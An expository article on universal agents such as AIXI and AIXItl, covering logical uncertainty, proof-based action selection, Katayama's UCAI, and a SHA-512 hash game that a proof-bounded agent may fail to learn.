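# How bounded universal agents handle logical uncertainty and hypotheses about their own observations

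## Universal agents and facts they cannot compute in time

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts with no specific knowledge of its environment and has to learn to act well in any environment a computer program could produce. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers also study bounded versions, which use limited computing time or proofs of limited length.

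Limiting a universal agent's computation creates two difficulties. The first is logical uncertainty, in which the agent has all the information needed to answer a question but lacks the answer because working it out would take too long. The second is that the agent's next observation may depend on the prediction it is about to make, because a bounded agent is an ordinary program that other programs can simulate.

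### Environments, percepts and the universal prior

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns writing to each other. In cycle $k$ the agent writes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, consisting of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. In chess, the observation could be the board position, and the reward could be 1 when the agent wins and 0 at all other times. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. Each machine has a private work tape, so the agent sees only the environment's output and has to infer the rule that produces it.

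The candidate environments are programs for one fixed universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. Write $\ell(q)$ for the length of program $q$ in bits. The universal prior, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. That is the chance of producing $q$ by tossing a fair coin for each of its bits, and every additional bit halves it. Leaving actions aside for the moment, the prior probability that the observations begin with a string $x$ is the summed weight of all programs whose output begins that way:

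$$\xi(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $x*$ stands for any string that starts with $x$. Solomonoff induction predicts by updating this prior with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to the observed symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

In an example with two programs, program C is 7 bits long and treats every symbol as a fair coin toss, while program A is 10 bits long and prints 010101… forever. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length matters.) Their weights start at $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-10}$, so C's weight is eight times A's. Suppose the sequence begins 0, 1, 0. A gave each of these symbols probability 1 and keeps its weight, while C gave each one probability one half and drops to $2^{-10}$. The weights are now equal, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is the average of the two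 predictions, three quarters. After ten alternating symbols, A's weight is 128 times C's. If a later symbol broke the pattern, A's weight would fall to zero permanently.

Strictly speaking, the sum above contains only programs with a definite output, and C is not one of them. But *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) points out that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so a family of programs can stand in for C. Each consists of a 7-bit instruction to copy out whatever follows, and then the symbols themselves. The programs that match $n$ given symbols have a joint weight of $2^{-(7+n)}$, the same as C would have had.

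Solomonoff proved that this method learns any computable rule. Suppose the symbols are binary and the shortest program for the true rule $\mu$ has $K(\mu)$ bits. The expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the first term is about 347. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must tend to zero. The bound concerns the number of symbols observed, not computing time.

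### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI applies the same prior to programs that take the agent's actions as input. Write $z_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, observation and reward together, and $a_{1:m}$ and $z_{1:m}$ for all the actions and all the percepts from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{z_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{z_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{z_m}\Bigl(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=z_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

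The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far and then continue with one particular possible future. The bracket is the total reward in that future. Summing over the possible percepts gives an expected reward, up to a constant factor that does not affect the choice of action. Each maximisation picks the best action at its cycle. Sums and maximisations alternate because each action may depend on the percepts before it.

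Suppose one cycle is left and two programs remain, with weights in the ratio four to one. Under the heavier program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the lighter one, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives a reward of 10. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 2 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the program under which that button gives any reward.

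All of this depends on the choice of $U$. For Solomonoff induction, the choice shifts the error bounds only by a constant. No such limit holds for AIXI, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes unlucky or adversarial choices of $U$ that make it behave very badly. AIXI is therefore "universal" in the range of environments it considers, but it is not guaranteed to behave well in each of them.

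### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

The condition under the last sum in AIXI's formula assumes that one knows what each program $q$ outputs, but a program of a few hundred bits may run for $10^{100}$ steps before it prints its next symbol. Bayesian reasoning in general makes a similar assumption. Updating on evidence $e$ requires the probability $P(e\mid h)$ for each hypothesis $h$, and LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* explains that nobody can evaluate this probability without knowing what $h$ implies.

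Philosophers call the assumption logical omniscience. As Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, it requires a Bayesian to be certain of every logical truth and never more confident in a claim than in any of its consequences. An argument due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti supports this requirement. It holds that a person's degrees of belief are irrational if they commit the person to bets that are sure to lose money. For example, someone who is only 90% certain of a logical truth should be glad to sell, for 91 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The statement is true in every logically possible world, so the seller always loses nine cents.

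The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, saw that coherence would require a person betting on a remote digit of $\pi$ to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the $10^{100}$th digit as an example. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, although nothing about the digit is random. But computing the digit also proves its value, and Yuan notes that coherent probabilities give every provable statement probability 1. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic should therefore be certain of one particular value, even though no one knows which value it is.

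Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not computed or proved. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a technical report by MIRI's Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. More computation would resolve this uncertainty, while further observation of the world would help only if it happened to reveal the answer.

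The philosopher Ian Hacking calls Savage's problem "entirely general". His solution, which Pettigrew extends, is to count a loss as certain only if it occurs in every world that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For someone who has not computed the digit of $\pi$, ten kinds of world remain possible, and a bet that gives each digit a probability of one tenth loses in some of them and wins in others. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it does not give a bounded reasoner a method for choosing probabilities, because coherence permits any ten that add up to one.

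### Hash functions and certificates

Cryptographic functions make much sharper test cases than a distant digit of $\pi$, because they are designed to make certain answers infeasible to compute, whereas the digit is hard to compute only because it is distant. A hash function is quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies SHA-512, which turns any message of fewer than $2^{128}$ bits into a 512-bit string called the message's hash. A preimage of a hash is an input that the function maps to that hash. NIST calls the function secure because finding a message for a given hash is computationally infeasible. No one has proved that SHA-512 is hard to invert, so confidence in it rests on the absence of any publicly known method.

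In what follows, "a hash" means the SHA-512 hash of a 256-bit string, the input length used in a game in the forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*. There are $2^{256}$ inputs and $2^{512}$ possible outputs, and two inputs might share an output, so at most one 512-bit string in $2^{256}$, or about one in $10^{77}$, is a hash. If SHA-512 behaves like a function chosen at random, the expected number of pairs of inputs that share an output is only about one half, so practically every hash has exactly one 256-bit preimage.

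Suppose someone is given a 512-bit string $h$ and wants to know whether it is the SHA-512 hash of some 256-bit input. If it is, that input, called the preimage, is a short certificate, meaning a string that allows a quick check of the fact. One run of SHA-512 confirms it. But a machine that tried $10^{18}$ inputs per second would need more than $10^{41}$ times the present age of the universe to go through all the possible ones.

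One input that hashes to $h$ is enough to prove that $h$ is a hash, but proving that it is not a hash requires ruling out all $2^{256}$ inputs. The obvious way is to compute the hash of every input. A shorter proof would need some structural feature of SHA-512 that excludes vast numbers of inputs at once, and no such feature is publicly known. An agent that has searched for a long time without finding a preimage has learned almost nothing about whether $h$ is a hash, since its search would almost certainly have failed either way.

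Very few 512-bit strings are hashes, but that proportion alone may be a poor guide to whether a given string is one. The strings an agent meets come from its environment and may not be representative of all strings. If a preimage has turned up for each of the last hundred strings, the next one is very probably a hash too.

An agent can have all the information it needs for a Bayesian update and still be unable to perform it. This happens when the agent compares two rules for what produces $h$. The first tosses a coin 512 times; the second tosses a coin 256 times and applies SHA-512 to the result. The first rule gives any string the probability $2^{-512}$. The second gives a string with one preimage the probability $2^{-256}$, and a string with no preimage the probability zero. Seeing $h$ should therefore either multiply the odds of the second rule by $2^{256}$ or eliminate that rule. Both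 rules are short programs, but an agent that has them and $h$ still cannot perform the update without learning whether $h$ has a preimage.

### Unlimited computation and the two bounds

AIXI can make this update because it can try all $2^{256}$ inputs. Suppose the program for the second rule is 5,000 bits longer than the first rule's, so it starts with odds of $2^{5000}$ to one against it. Each hash shifts the odds toward the second rule by a factor of $2^{256}$, so after twenty hashes the second rule is more probable, even if the environment has never shown a preimage.

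Hutter makes the same point about encrypted messages. Given a public key and a message encrypted with it, AIXI has very little to learn, because "factor the key, then decrypt" is a short program. That program is hopelessly slow, but AIXI's efficiency is measured in interaction cycles, not computing time. Hutter regards separating these two kinds of efficiency as a key insight of the theory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of mind with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold every possible game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do in response to given inputs.

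No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that finite computation cannot even approximate them. A real machine therefore has to use a bounded version of the agent, and there are two main ways to bound it.

The first approach restricts the agent to what it can prove. Hutter's AIXItl runs all programs up to a limit of length and time and follows the one with the highest proved estimate of future reward. Such an agent can use the statement that $h$ is a hash only if a short enough proof is available, and there may be no such proof while the preimage is unknown.

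The second way restricts the agent to what it can compute in time. A time-bounded mixture is a weighted average of all predictors up to a given length that produce an answer within a given time. A predictor that has to invert SHA-512 before answering takes too long and is excluded. A predictor that gives a probability for the next symbol without inverting the hash is included, and its weight rises or falls depending on how well it predicts the symbols that follow.

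## How AIXItl chooses actions by proof

In every cycle, AIXItl runs all programs within its limits of length and time and takes the action that one of them proposes. Identifying the best proposal is difficult because no algorithm can compute how much reward a program should expect under the universal prior. In Hutter's solution, each program rates its own proposal, and AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves.

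AIXItl runs candidate agents, which are programs that read a history and write an action. Hutter first considers limiting the environment programs instead, which gives a time-bounded mixture. An agent that uses this mixture must still search every possible sequence of future actions and percepts, and he notes that a chess program limited to such brute-force search plays very badly. A candidate agent can use any shortcut that fits within its length and time limits.

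### Claimed rewards

In cycle $k$, a candidate $p$ reads the history and writes a number $w_k$ and an action $a_k$. The number is the candidate's claimed reward, an estimate of the total reward from cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's life if $p$ chooses every remaining action. Other candidates may have chosen the earlier actions, so $p$ must be able to continue from a history it would not have produced.

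Hutter measures the claim against the value of $p$ under the universal prior. Write $H$ for the history before cycle $k$. The value is

$$V_k^p(H)=\sum_{q\text{ fits }H}2^{-\ell(q)}\bigl(r_k^{pq}+\cdots+r_m^{pq}\bigr)$$

The sum covers environment programs $q$ of every length that respond to the actions in $H$ with the percepts in $H$. The bracket is the total reward that follows if $p$ acts and $q$ responds from cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. A candidate is a valid approximation, written $\mathrm{VA}(p)$, if its claim never exceeds this value:

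$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\iff w_k^p(H)\le V_k^p(H)\ \text{ for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } H$$

AIXItl checks the condition only once, before the first cycle, so the condition also covers histories that never occur. It rules out only claims that are too high, so a candidate that always claims zero is valid if rewards cannot be negative.

In the earlier example of the agent with two buttons and one cycle left, suppose the program that rewards the left button with 1 is 7 bits long and the program that rewards the right button with 10 is 9 bits long. Their weights are then 4/512 and 1/512, so pressing left has a value of 4/512 and pressing right has a value of 10/512. If the candidates for each button output these full values, AIXItl presses the right button, as AIXI would.

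Suppose the 9-bit program runs for so long that no candidate can compute its output, and no short proof establishes what it is. A valid candidate for the right button then cannot justify a claim above zero, so it claims zero and AIXItl presses the left button.

### Lower bounds on the value

The values in this example are small because Hutter leaves out the last step of a Bayesian update, dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the history. Here that total is 5/512, and dividing by it gives expected rewards of 0.8 for left and 2 for right. As in AIXI's formula, this constant factor does not affect which choice is best, and leaving it out makes it possible to approximate the value from below.

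One can approximate an action's value from below by running more and more environment programs for longer and longer. Whenever a program fits the history, one adds its weight multiplied by the reward it would give. Rewards are never negative, so the running total never falls, and it approaches the true value without exceeding it. A candidate can therefore safely claim any intermediate total. For example, a candidate that has found only the 7-bit program can claim 4/512 for the left button, whatever other programs exist.

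The division would remove this guarantee. The expected reward for the left button is 1 when only the 7-bit program is counted, but it falls to 0.8 once the 9-bit program is also found, so a claim of 1 would have been too high. To rule out such a fall, a candidate would have to account for every other environment program that fits the history.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study these conditions more generally in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They observe that conditioning on a history often makes a probability impossible to approximate from below, but that an agent can just as well maximise the sum over the futures that begin with that history, without dividing by the history's probability. They also show why rewards must not be negative. If every reward is zero or negative, the value can be approximated from above but typically not from below, so a candidate cannot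 safely claim a value.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) states that the restriction on rewards is easy to remove by adding a constant to all of them. The constant leaves all choices unchanged if every environment program always produces another percept. But some programs in AIXI's prior get stuck, and for these the constant raises the value of actions that keep the environment running compared with actions that might stop it.

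A list of environment programs that fit the history, with the rewards they would give, is thus a certificate for a claim. Anyone can check the list by running the programs, but finding them may be much harder. Suppose the history contains the SHA-512 hash of a 256-bit string. One program that fits the history spells out the 512-bit hash bit by bit. Another contains the 256-bit preimage and computes the hash from it, which saves 256 bits but requires the code for SHA-512. Both programs count toward the value. To include the second in a claim, a candidate needs the preimage or some other proof that the program exists.

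A proof can establish a program's output without running the program. Hutter mentions tasks such as computing the digits of $\pi$, for which there are short, slow programs and long, quick ones. If a short proof shows that a slow program and a quick one have the same output, a candidate can run the quick one and count the slow one's larger weight. This matters because short, slow programs contribute most of the value.

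### The algorithm

AIXItl has three limits: the length $l$ of a candidate in bits, the time $t$ that a candidate may use in each cycle, and the length $l_P$ of a proof. It also needs a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference in which one can state $\mathrm{VA}(p)$. Hutter gives the procedure in nine steps:

1. Write out all $2^{l_P}$ strings of $l_P$ bits and read each one as a proof in the formal system. Keep every program $p$ for which one of the strings proves $\mathrm{VA}(p)$.
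2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If a program has not written a claim and an action after $t$ steps, stop it, set its claim to zero and fill in an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every program on the history so far, continuing its computation from the previous cycle.
6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Output that program's action.
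8. Receive the next percept from the environment.
9. Begin the next cycle at step 5.

The agent searches through proofs only once, before it observes anything, but a candidate can still reason about the current history when it runs in step 5. Hutter describes candidates that check each claimed value before they output it, and output zero whenever the check fails. Proving that such a candidate is valid only requires showing that its checking routine is sound, so the proof can be fairly simple even if the candidate chooses its actions in a complicated way.

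Each program continues its earlier computation, so it can also spread a long calculation over many cycles, as long as it writes a claim and an action within $t$ steps in each cycle.

### The optimality theorem and its costs

Hutter's theorem concerns any candidate $p$ that meets three conditions: it has at most $l$ bits, it uses at most $t$ steps per cycle, and there is a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ of at most $l_P$ bits. For every such $p$, every cycle $k$ and every history $H$,

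$$w_k^{\text{AIXItl}}(H)\ge w_k^p(H)$$

where AIXItl's own claim is the highest claim it finds in step 6. Hutter expresses this by calling AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$. The proof is immediate, since $p$ is one of the programs among which AIXItl takes the maximum.

The theorem also states the costs, up to constant factors:

$$t_{\text{setup}}=O\bigl(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}\bigr),\qquad t_{\text{cycle}}=O\bigl(2^{l}\cdot t\bigr)$$

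The setup time comes from checking $2^{l_P}$ strings, at about $l_P^2$ steps each. (An earlier version of the theory, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had $l_P$ in place of $l_P^2$.) The cycle time comes from running up to $2^l$ candidates for $t$ steps each. The program for AIXItl is very short, of order $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$, because it contains only a fixed procedure and the three limits.

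Suppose $l$ is 20 bits, $t$ is 1,000 steps and $l_P$ is 50 bits, and ignore the constant factors. There are about a million candidates, so a cycle takes about $10^9$ steps, or one second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The setup takes about $2.8\times10^{18}$ steps, or 89 years on the same machine. The agent would have to run for 2.7 billion cycles before its acting time equaled its setup time.

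A proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ must contain the statement it proves, which includes $p$, so the limit on proof length, $l_P$, must be much larger than the limit on program length, $l$. Even with programs of 100 bits and proofs of 1,000 bits, which are far too short to be useful, the setup takes about $10^{307}$ steps. Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large but a familiar drawback of such methods, and he concedes that the setup time limits the theorem's practical significance. Ideally, an agent using only time $t$ would match every agent that uses time $t$, but he suspects that no such agent exists.

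### Claimed reward and received reward

The theorem compares the rewards that candidates claim, which can differ from the rewards they earn. A candidate that wins every game of chess but always claims zero is valid, and this is easy to prove. The theorem holds for it because AIXItl's claim is never below zero. Yet AIXItl will ignore its moves whenever another candidate makes a positive claim, even if the other candidate plays much worse.

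Hutter's informal summary of the theorem is that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is such a solution. The theorem supports this only for solutions that can justify their actions with high claims, a restriction Hutter states when he discusses the limitations.

A valid claim may also fail to predict the reward AIXItl receives, because the claim assumes that the same candidate stays in control. Suppose candidate A begins a plan that yields a reward in cycle 3, and correctly claims 0.02 in cycle 1. In cycle 2 it proposes the next step but lacks the time to justify it, so it claims zero. Candidate B claims 0.001 for something else, takes over and abandons the plan. Neither candidate has claimed too much, and AIXItl has followed the highest claim each time, but it never receives the reward on which A's first claim was based. Hutter raises the related worry that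 a candidate may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle. He gives the example of chess, where it is hard to take over another player's strategy halfway through a game but easy to change players between games.

Finally, the value is an expectation under the universal prior, so AIXItl depends on the choice of universal machine just as AIXI does. One of the harmful choices in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* is the "dogmatic prior", which gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives no reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI then keeps to that policy, however arbitrary it is, unless the policy's expected reward falls close to zero. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that AIXItl shares this problem.

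### Good programs without short proofs

Some candidate programs that would act well never gain control. Hutter describes programs that find good actions quickly but would need an unreasonably long time to justify them with a high value claim. He doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, any program makes good decisions without some kind of justification, but he accepts that the justification may not translate into a value estimate. For example, a chess program might choose a move because it protects the king, which may be an excellent reason but is not a lower bound on a sum over environment programs.

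Other candidates fail at step 1. Even a valid approximation fails if the formal system cannot prove that it is valid, or if the shortest proof is longer than $l_P$ bits. Raising $l_P$ helps only in the second case.

Leike shows that this can exclude every candidate at once. His proof uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a side program that never halts, though the axioms cannot prove this. If the axioms are consistent, a program that searches them for a contradiction is an example. Leike modifies the universal machine so that it also runs the side program whenever it runs a candidate. If the side program halted, the candidate's claim would become 2, which exceeds the highest possible value of 1 in his version of the theory.

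Since the side program never halts, the modified machine behaves exactly like the original. But the axioms now imply that if the side program halts, no candidate is valid. A proof that some candidate is valid would therefore also prove that the side program never halts, and there is no such proof. So Step 1 keeps no programs, however large $l_P$ is. The machine is contrived, and nothing suggests that an ordinary machine would have this effect. Still, it shows that AIXItl can fail because of what its formal system cannot prove, even when every program behaves normally.

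### Encrypted messages

Hutter discusses how AIXItl would handle messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used method whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt quickly, but as far as anyone knows, finding them from a large key is infeasible. AIXI can factor any key, so it can decrypt the messages. Hutter says that no practical setup time would be long enough for AIXItl to find the factors. In theory, a long enough setup would let it find them once, and decryption would then be easy.

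This could happen because, if $l$ is large enough, one of the candidates has the right prime written into its code. When the key appears, that candidate can confirm the prime with a single division and then decrypt every message that uses the key. AIXItl cannot factor the key in the ordinary sense during the setup, because the setup ends before the agent has seen any key.

For a key of 2,048 bits, each prime has about 1,024 bits, so the candidate is at least roughly that long and the proof of its validity is longer. The setup must therefore search more than $2^{1024}$ strings, which is more work than trying every possible factor. The method also works only for keys whose factors fit into a candidate. If the environment used a new key in every cycle, a candidate would have to factor each one in the time available during the agent's life. No agent within the limits $l$ and $t$ could do better,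 so the theorem would still hold, but AIXItl could not read the messages.

### Convergence to AIXI

Given enough time, some valid candidate comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value, which is the value AIXI would achieve. One can build such a candidate by running the procedure that approximates this value from below for a fixed number of steps, then using the best action and lower bound found so far. As the number of steps grows, the claimed value approaches AIXI's. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ go to infinity, but he does not specify the sense or give a proof.

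Leike rejects this expectation. He calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and says that it does not converge to AIXI, unlike a simpler method that uses no proofs. The simpler method approximates each action's value for as long as time allows, then takes the action that looks best. Given enough time, its choice settles on an action whose value is as close to the optimum as one likes. But as Hutter remarks about approximations of this kind, one can never be sure that the choice has settled, and convergence is extremely slow.

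More recently, Wyeth and Hutter have said that AIXItl can be shown to converge where the value can be approximated from below, depending on the strength of the proof system. They cite a theorem in a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt for the convergence, and Leike's thesis for the condition. This is consistent with both earlier statements. Leike's modified machine shows that AIXItl does not converge in every case, since a set of candidates that stays empty cannot approach the value. It does not rule out convergence where the formal system can prove that the approximating candidates are valid.

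### UCAI

Katayama's UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI) makes AIXI computable without using proofs about candidates. It calculates each action's expected reward directly from AIXI's formula, but considers only environment programs that are certain to produce each percept after finitely many steps. Some programming languages guarantee this by not allowing programs to run forever. UCAI sets no limit on the length of these programs and no fixed limit on their running time.

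An environment program can still simulate any computer under this restriction. It only has to finish its work for the current cycle, so it can carry out one step of the simulation and continue in the next cycle. Katayama argues that this is enough to model the real world, since there is no reason to expect the world to complete an arbitrarily long computation within one cycle.

There are still infinitely many environment programs, so UCAI can never add up all their contributions, but it does not need to because the weights of the longer programs eventually become negligible. Suppose the total reward is at most 1 and the programs that UCAI has not yet run have a joint weight of at most 0.001. If the left button's sum so far is 0.30 and the right button's is 0.25, the remaining programs cannot reverse the order, so UCAI can press the left button. Katayama proves that UCAI can calculate the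 value of every action to any desired precision this way.

If there were an exact tie, UCAI would calculate digits forever without finding a difference. Katayama therefore reduces the weight of each program by a tiny random amount, and suggests at most one part in $2^{64}$. With probability 1 this removes accidental ties, so UCAI decides after finitely many steps.

In Hutter's definition of AIXItl, $l$ and $t$ limit the length and running time of the candidate agents. The value that bounds these agents' claims is a sum over environment programs of every length and running time. Katayama says that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl because AIXItl limits the length and running time of its environment programs, but that description fits Hutter's time-bounded mixture instead. UCAI does consider more environments than that mixture, but it leaves out programs that never finish, which the sum in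 AIXItl includes. However, AIXItl cannot establish every term of that sum.

UCAI is computable, but its decisions have no time limit. There are $2^{256}$ programs that apply SHA-512 to a 256-bit string written into their code, and all of them finish. UCAI can therefore determine whether a given string is one of these hashes by running every program, as AIXI does. Katayama suggests that if a deadline interrupts the calculation, UCAI should choose at random among the actions tied for best on the digits calculated so far.

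After a long history, this would often amount to choosing among all the actions. Katayama's formula, like Hutter's, doesn't divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history. If the history contains 256 unpredictable bits, the programs that fit it are at least about 256 bits long, and every action has a value of around $2^{-256}$ or less. To find the first digit in which two actions differ, UCAI has to run essentially every program up to about that length, whether or not the bits have anything to do with a hash. A candidate in AIXItl can avoid this search by copying the observed bits into an environment program, checking that the program fits, and claiming the small reward that follows from it.

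## A game with hashes that AIXItl may fail to learn

A candidate in AIXItl can base its claim only on environment programs that provably fit the history. This is a handicap if the history always contains a fact that no candidate can check in time. The post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a simple game that puts such a fact into every round. LessWrong's *AIXI* index page dates the post to 27 January 2014 and lists its author as itaibn0.

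### The rules

In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string $h$ and then presses one of two buttons, marked 0 and 1. After the press, the player sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose SHA-512 hash is $h$. Pressing 1 earns a dollar and pressing 0 earns nothing.

The strings don't affect the payment, so the best policy is to press 1 every time. The player sees the preimage, which would confirm that $h$ is a hash, only after choosing.

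The two strings of round $n$ are $h_n$ and $s_n$. When the player chooses in round $n$, the history contains $n-1$ complete rounds, in which every string turned out to be a hash, followed by the unverified string $h_n$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose round $n$ is the last, so only one dollar is at stake. Suppose also, for now, that no candidate in AIXItl can find $s_n$.

### How AIXI learns to press 1

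The post argues that AIXI will mostly press 1, although the author admits having no proof. The programs that should dominate AIXI's prior contain a list of random 256-bit strings. In each round, such a program takes the next string from the list, shows its hash, pays a dollar if the agent presses 1, and then shows the string. If the code takes $c$ bits, a program that has produced $h_n$ is $c+256n$ bits long. AIXI can find one that fits the history by trying every possible $s_n$.

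The author expects AIXI to press 0 occasionally, for two reasons. The first is exploration, which is useless in a last round. The second is that the post's models must also encode the agent's button presses, which would give AIXI an incentive to keep its presses simple. The second reason does not apply to AIXI as Hutter defines it, because environment programs receive the agent's actions as input, so they don't need to encode them.

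AIXI also has to consider programs in which the rule changes now, so that 1 has paid in every round so far but 0 pays in round $n$. These programs fit the history equally well. Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it is blue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the problem with programs. In Python, printing zeros forever takes two short lines, while printing ten zeros and then ones forever also takes a counter and a limit.

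The limit makes a late change harder to accommodate. A program in which the payment changes in round $n$ has to specify $n$, which takes about $K(n)$ bits, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $n$. For most numbers, $K(n)$ lies between roughly $\log_2 n$ and $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$, so it grows slowly as the game goes on. The program also needs $d$ bits to reverse the payment. AIXI's odds against a reversal in round $n$ are therefore about $2^{K(n)+d}$ to one.

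*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a theorem of this kind for computable sequences. The universal prior assigns a deviation at step $n$ a probability of at most about $2^{2Km-K(n)}$, where $Km$ is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Since $Km$ does not depend on $n$, this bound falls as $n$ becomes harder to specify. The fall is uneven because some large numbers have short descriptions. A change in round 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) takes fewer bits to specify than one in round 1,048,571, so AIXI assigns the first a slightly higher probability. The theorem does not directly cover the hash game, because the game's strings are random, but confidence grows there for the same reason.

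For comparison, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, and put the probability that it would not rise on the next at 1 in 1,826,215. His formula differs from the universal prior, but under both, a long record of regular events makes an exception at the next step less likely.

### The cost of an unverified string

AIXItl cannot use the program that fits best, because no candidate can prove that the program exists without showing that $h_n$ has a preimage. The post's proposed "ad hoc fix" is for a candidate to use an environment program that computes the hashes for the first $n-1$ rounds but treats $h_n$ as an arbitrary string. This program certainly fits the history, because it contains a copy of $h_n$.

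The copy takes 512 bits, while the preimage would have taken 256. The program also has to specify that the exception occurs in round $n$, which takes $K(n)$ bits, and it needs perhaps $e$ bits of code for handling the exception. Its length is therefore

$$c+256(n-1)+512+K(n)+e=c+256n+256+K(n)+e$$

It has a rival in which, in round $n$ alone, $h_n$ is an arbitrary string and 0 earns the reward instead of 1. The rival can specify $n$ once for both changes, so reversing the reward takes only $d$ additional bits.

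The table gives the length of each program beyond $c+256n$. The examples assume that $d$ is 10 and $e$ is 20. They also assume that $K(n)$ is 15 near round 1,000 and 25 near round 1,000,000, which are typical values for numbers of those sizes.

| Round $n$ in the environment program | Extra bits | Near round 1,000 | Near round 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_n$ is a hash and 1 pays | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
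| $h_n$ is a hash and 0 pays | $K(n)+d$ | 25 | 35 |
| $h_n$ is arbitrary and 1 pays | $256+K(n)+e$ | 291 | 301 |
| $h_n$ is arbitrary and 0 pays | $256+K(n)+e+d$ | 301 | 311 |

AIXI can use all four programs, and the two in which $h_n$ is a hash have nearly all the weight. Its odds in favour of button 1 are about 34 million to one near round 1,000 and rise to about 34 billion to one near round 1,000,000. AIXItl can use only the two programs in which $h_n$ is arbitrary. Their lengths differ by ten bits at both points, so the highest provable claim for button 1 is 1,024 times the highest for button 0, however long the game lasts.

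Once round $n$ is over, the agent has seen whether 1 paid, and this rules out the program in which the payment changed in round $n$. But the next round brings another unverified string, and another program in which the payment changes in round $n+1$. Nothing in the history contradicts this new program, because the program agrees with the ordinary rule about every round up to $n$. The post concludes that AIXItl has to treat the present string, and therefore the present time, as special, and so cannot learn from experience.

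The figure of 1,024 depends on the assumed value of $d$, but the conclusion holds even if the program doesn't specify $n$ as a number. A program could instead use an efficient code to mark each round as ordinary or exceptional. Marking only the latest round as exceptional would again take a number of bits that grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The program could then reverse the payment in any round marked exceptional, and the number of extra bits needed for the reversal would still not grow with $n$.

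### A claim has to be valid for every string

A candidate could assume that $h_n$ is a hash, as all the earlier strings were, and claim $2^{-(c+256n)}$ for pressing 1. This claim would be correct in the actual game, because $h_n$ is a hash there.

AIXItl would still reject the candidate, because the candidate's claims must also be valid on histories where any other 512-bit string follows the same $n-1$ rounds. Almost none of those strings are hashes, and for nearly all of them the true value near round 1,000 is about $2^{-291}$ times what the candidate claims.

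Discounting the claim to allow for doubt does not solve the problem. Cutting the claim to a millionth would reduce it by a factor of about $2^{20}$, but the required reduction is a factor of about $2^{291}$, far more than any realistic degree of doubt would justify. Except for strings with a simple pattern, which have short programs of their own, the candidate may make the larger claim only if it has established that the string is a hash.

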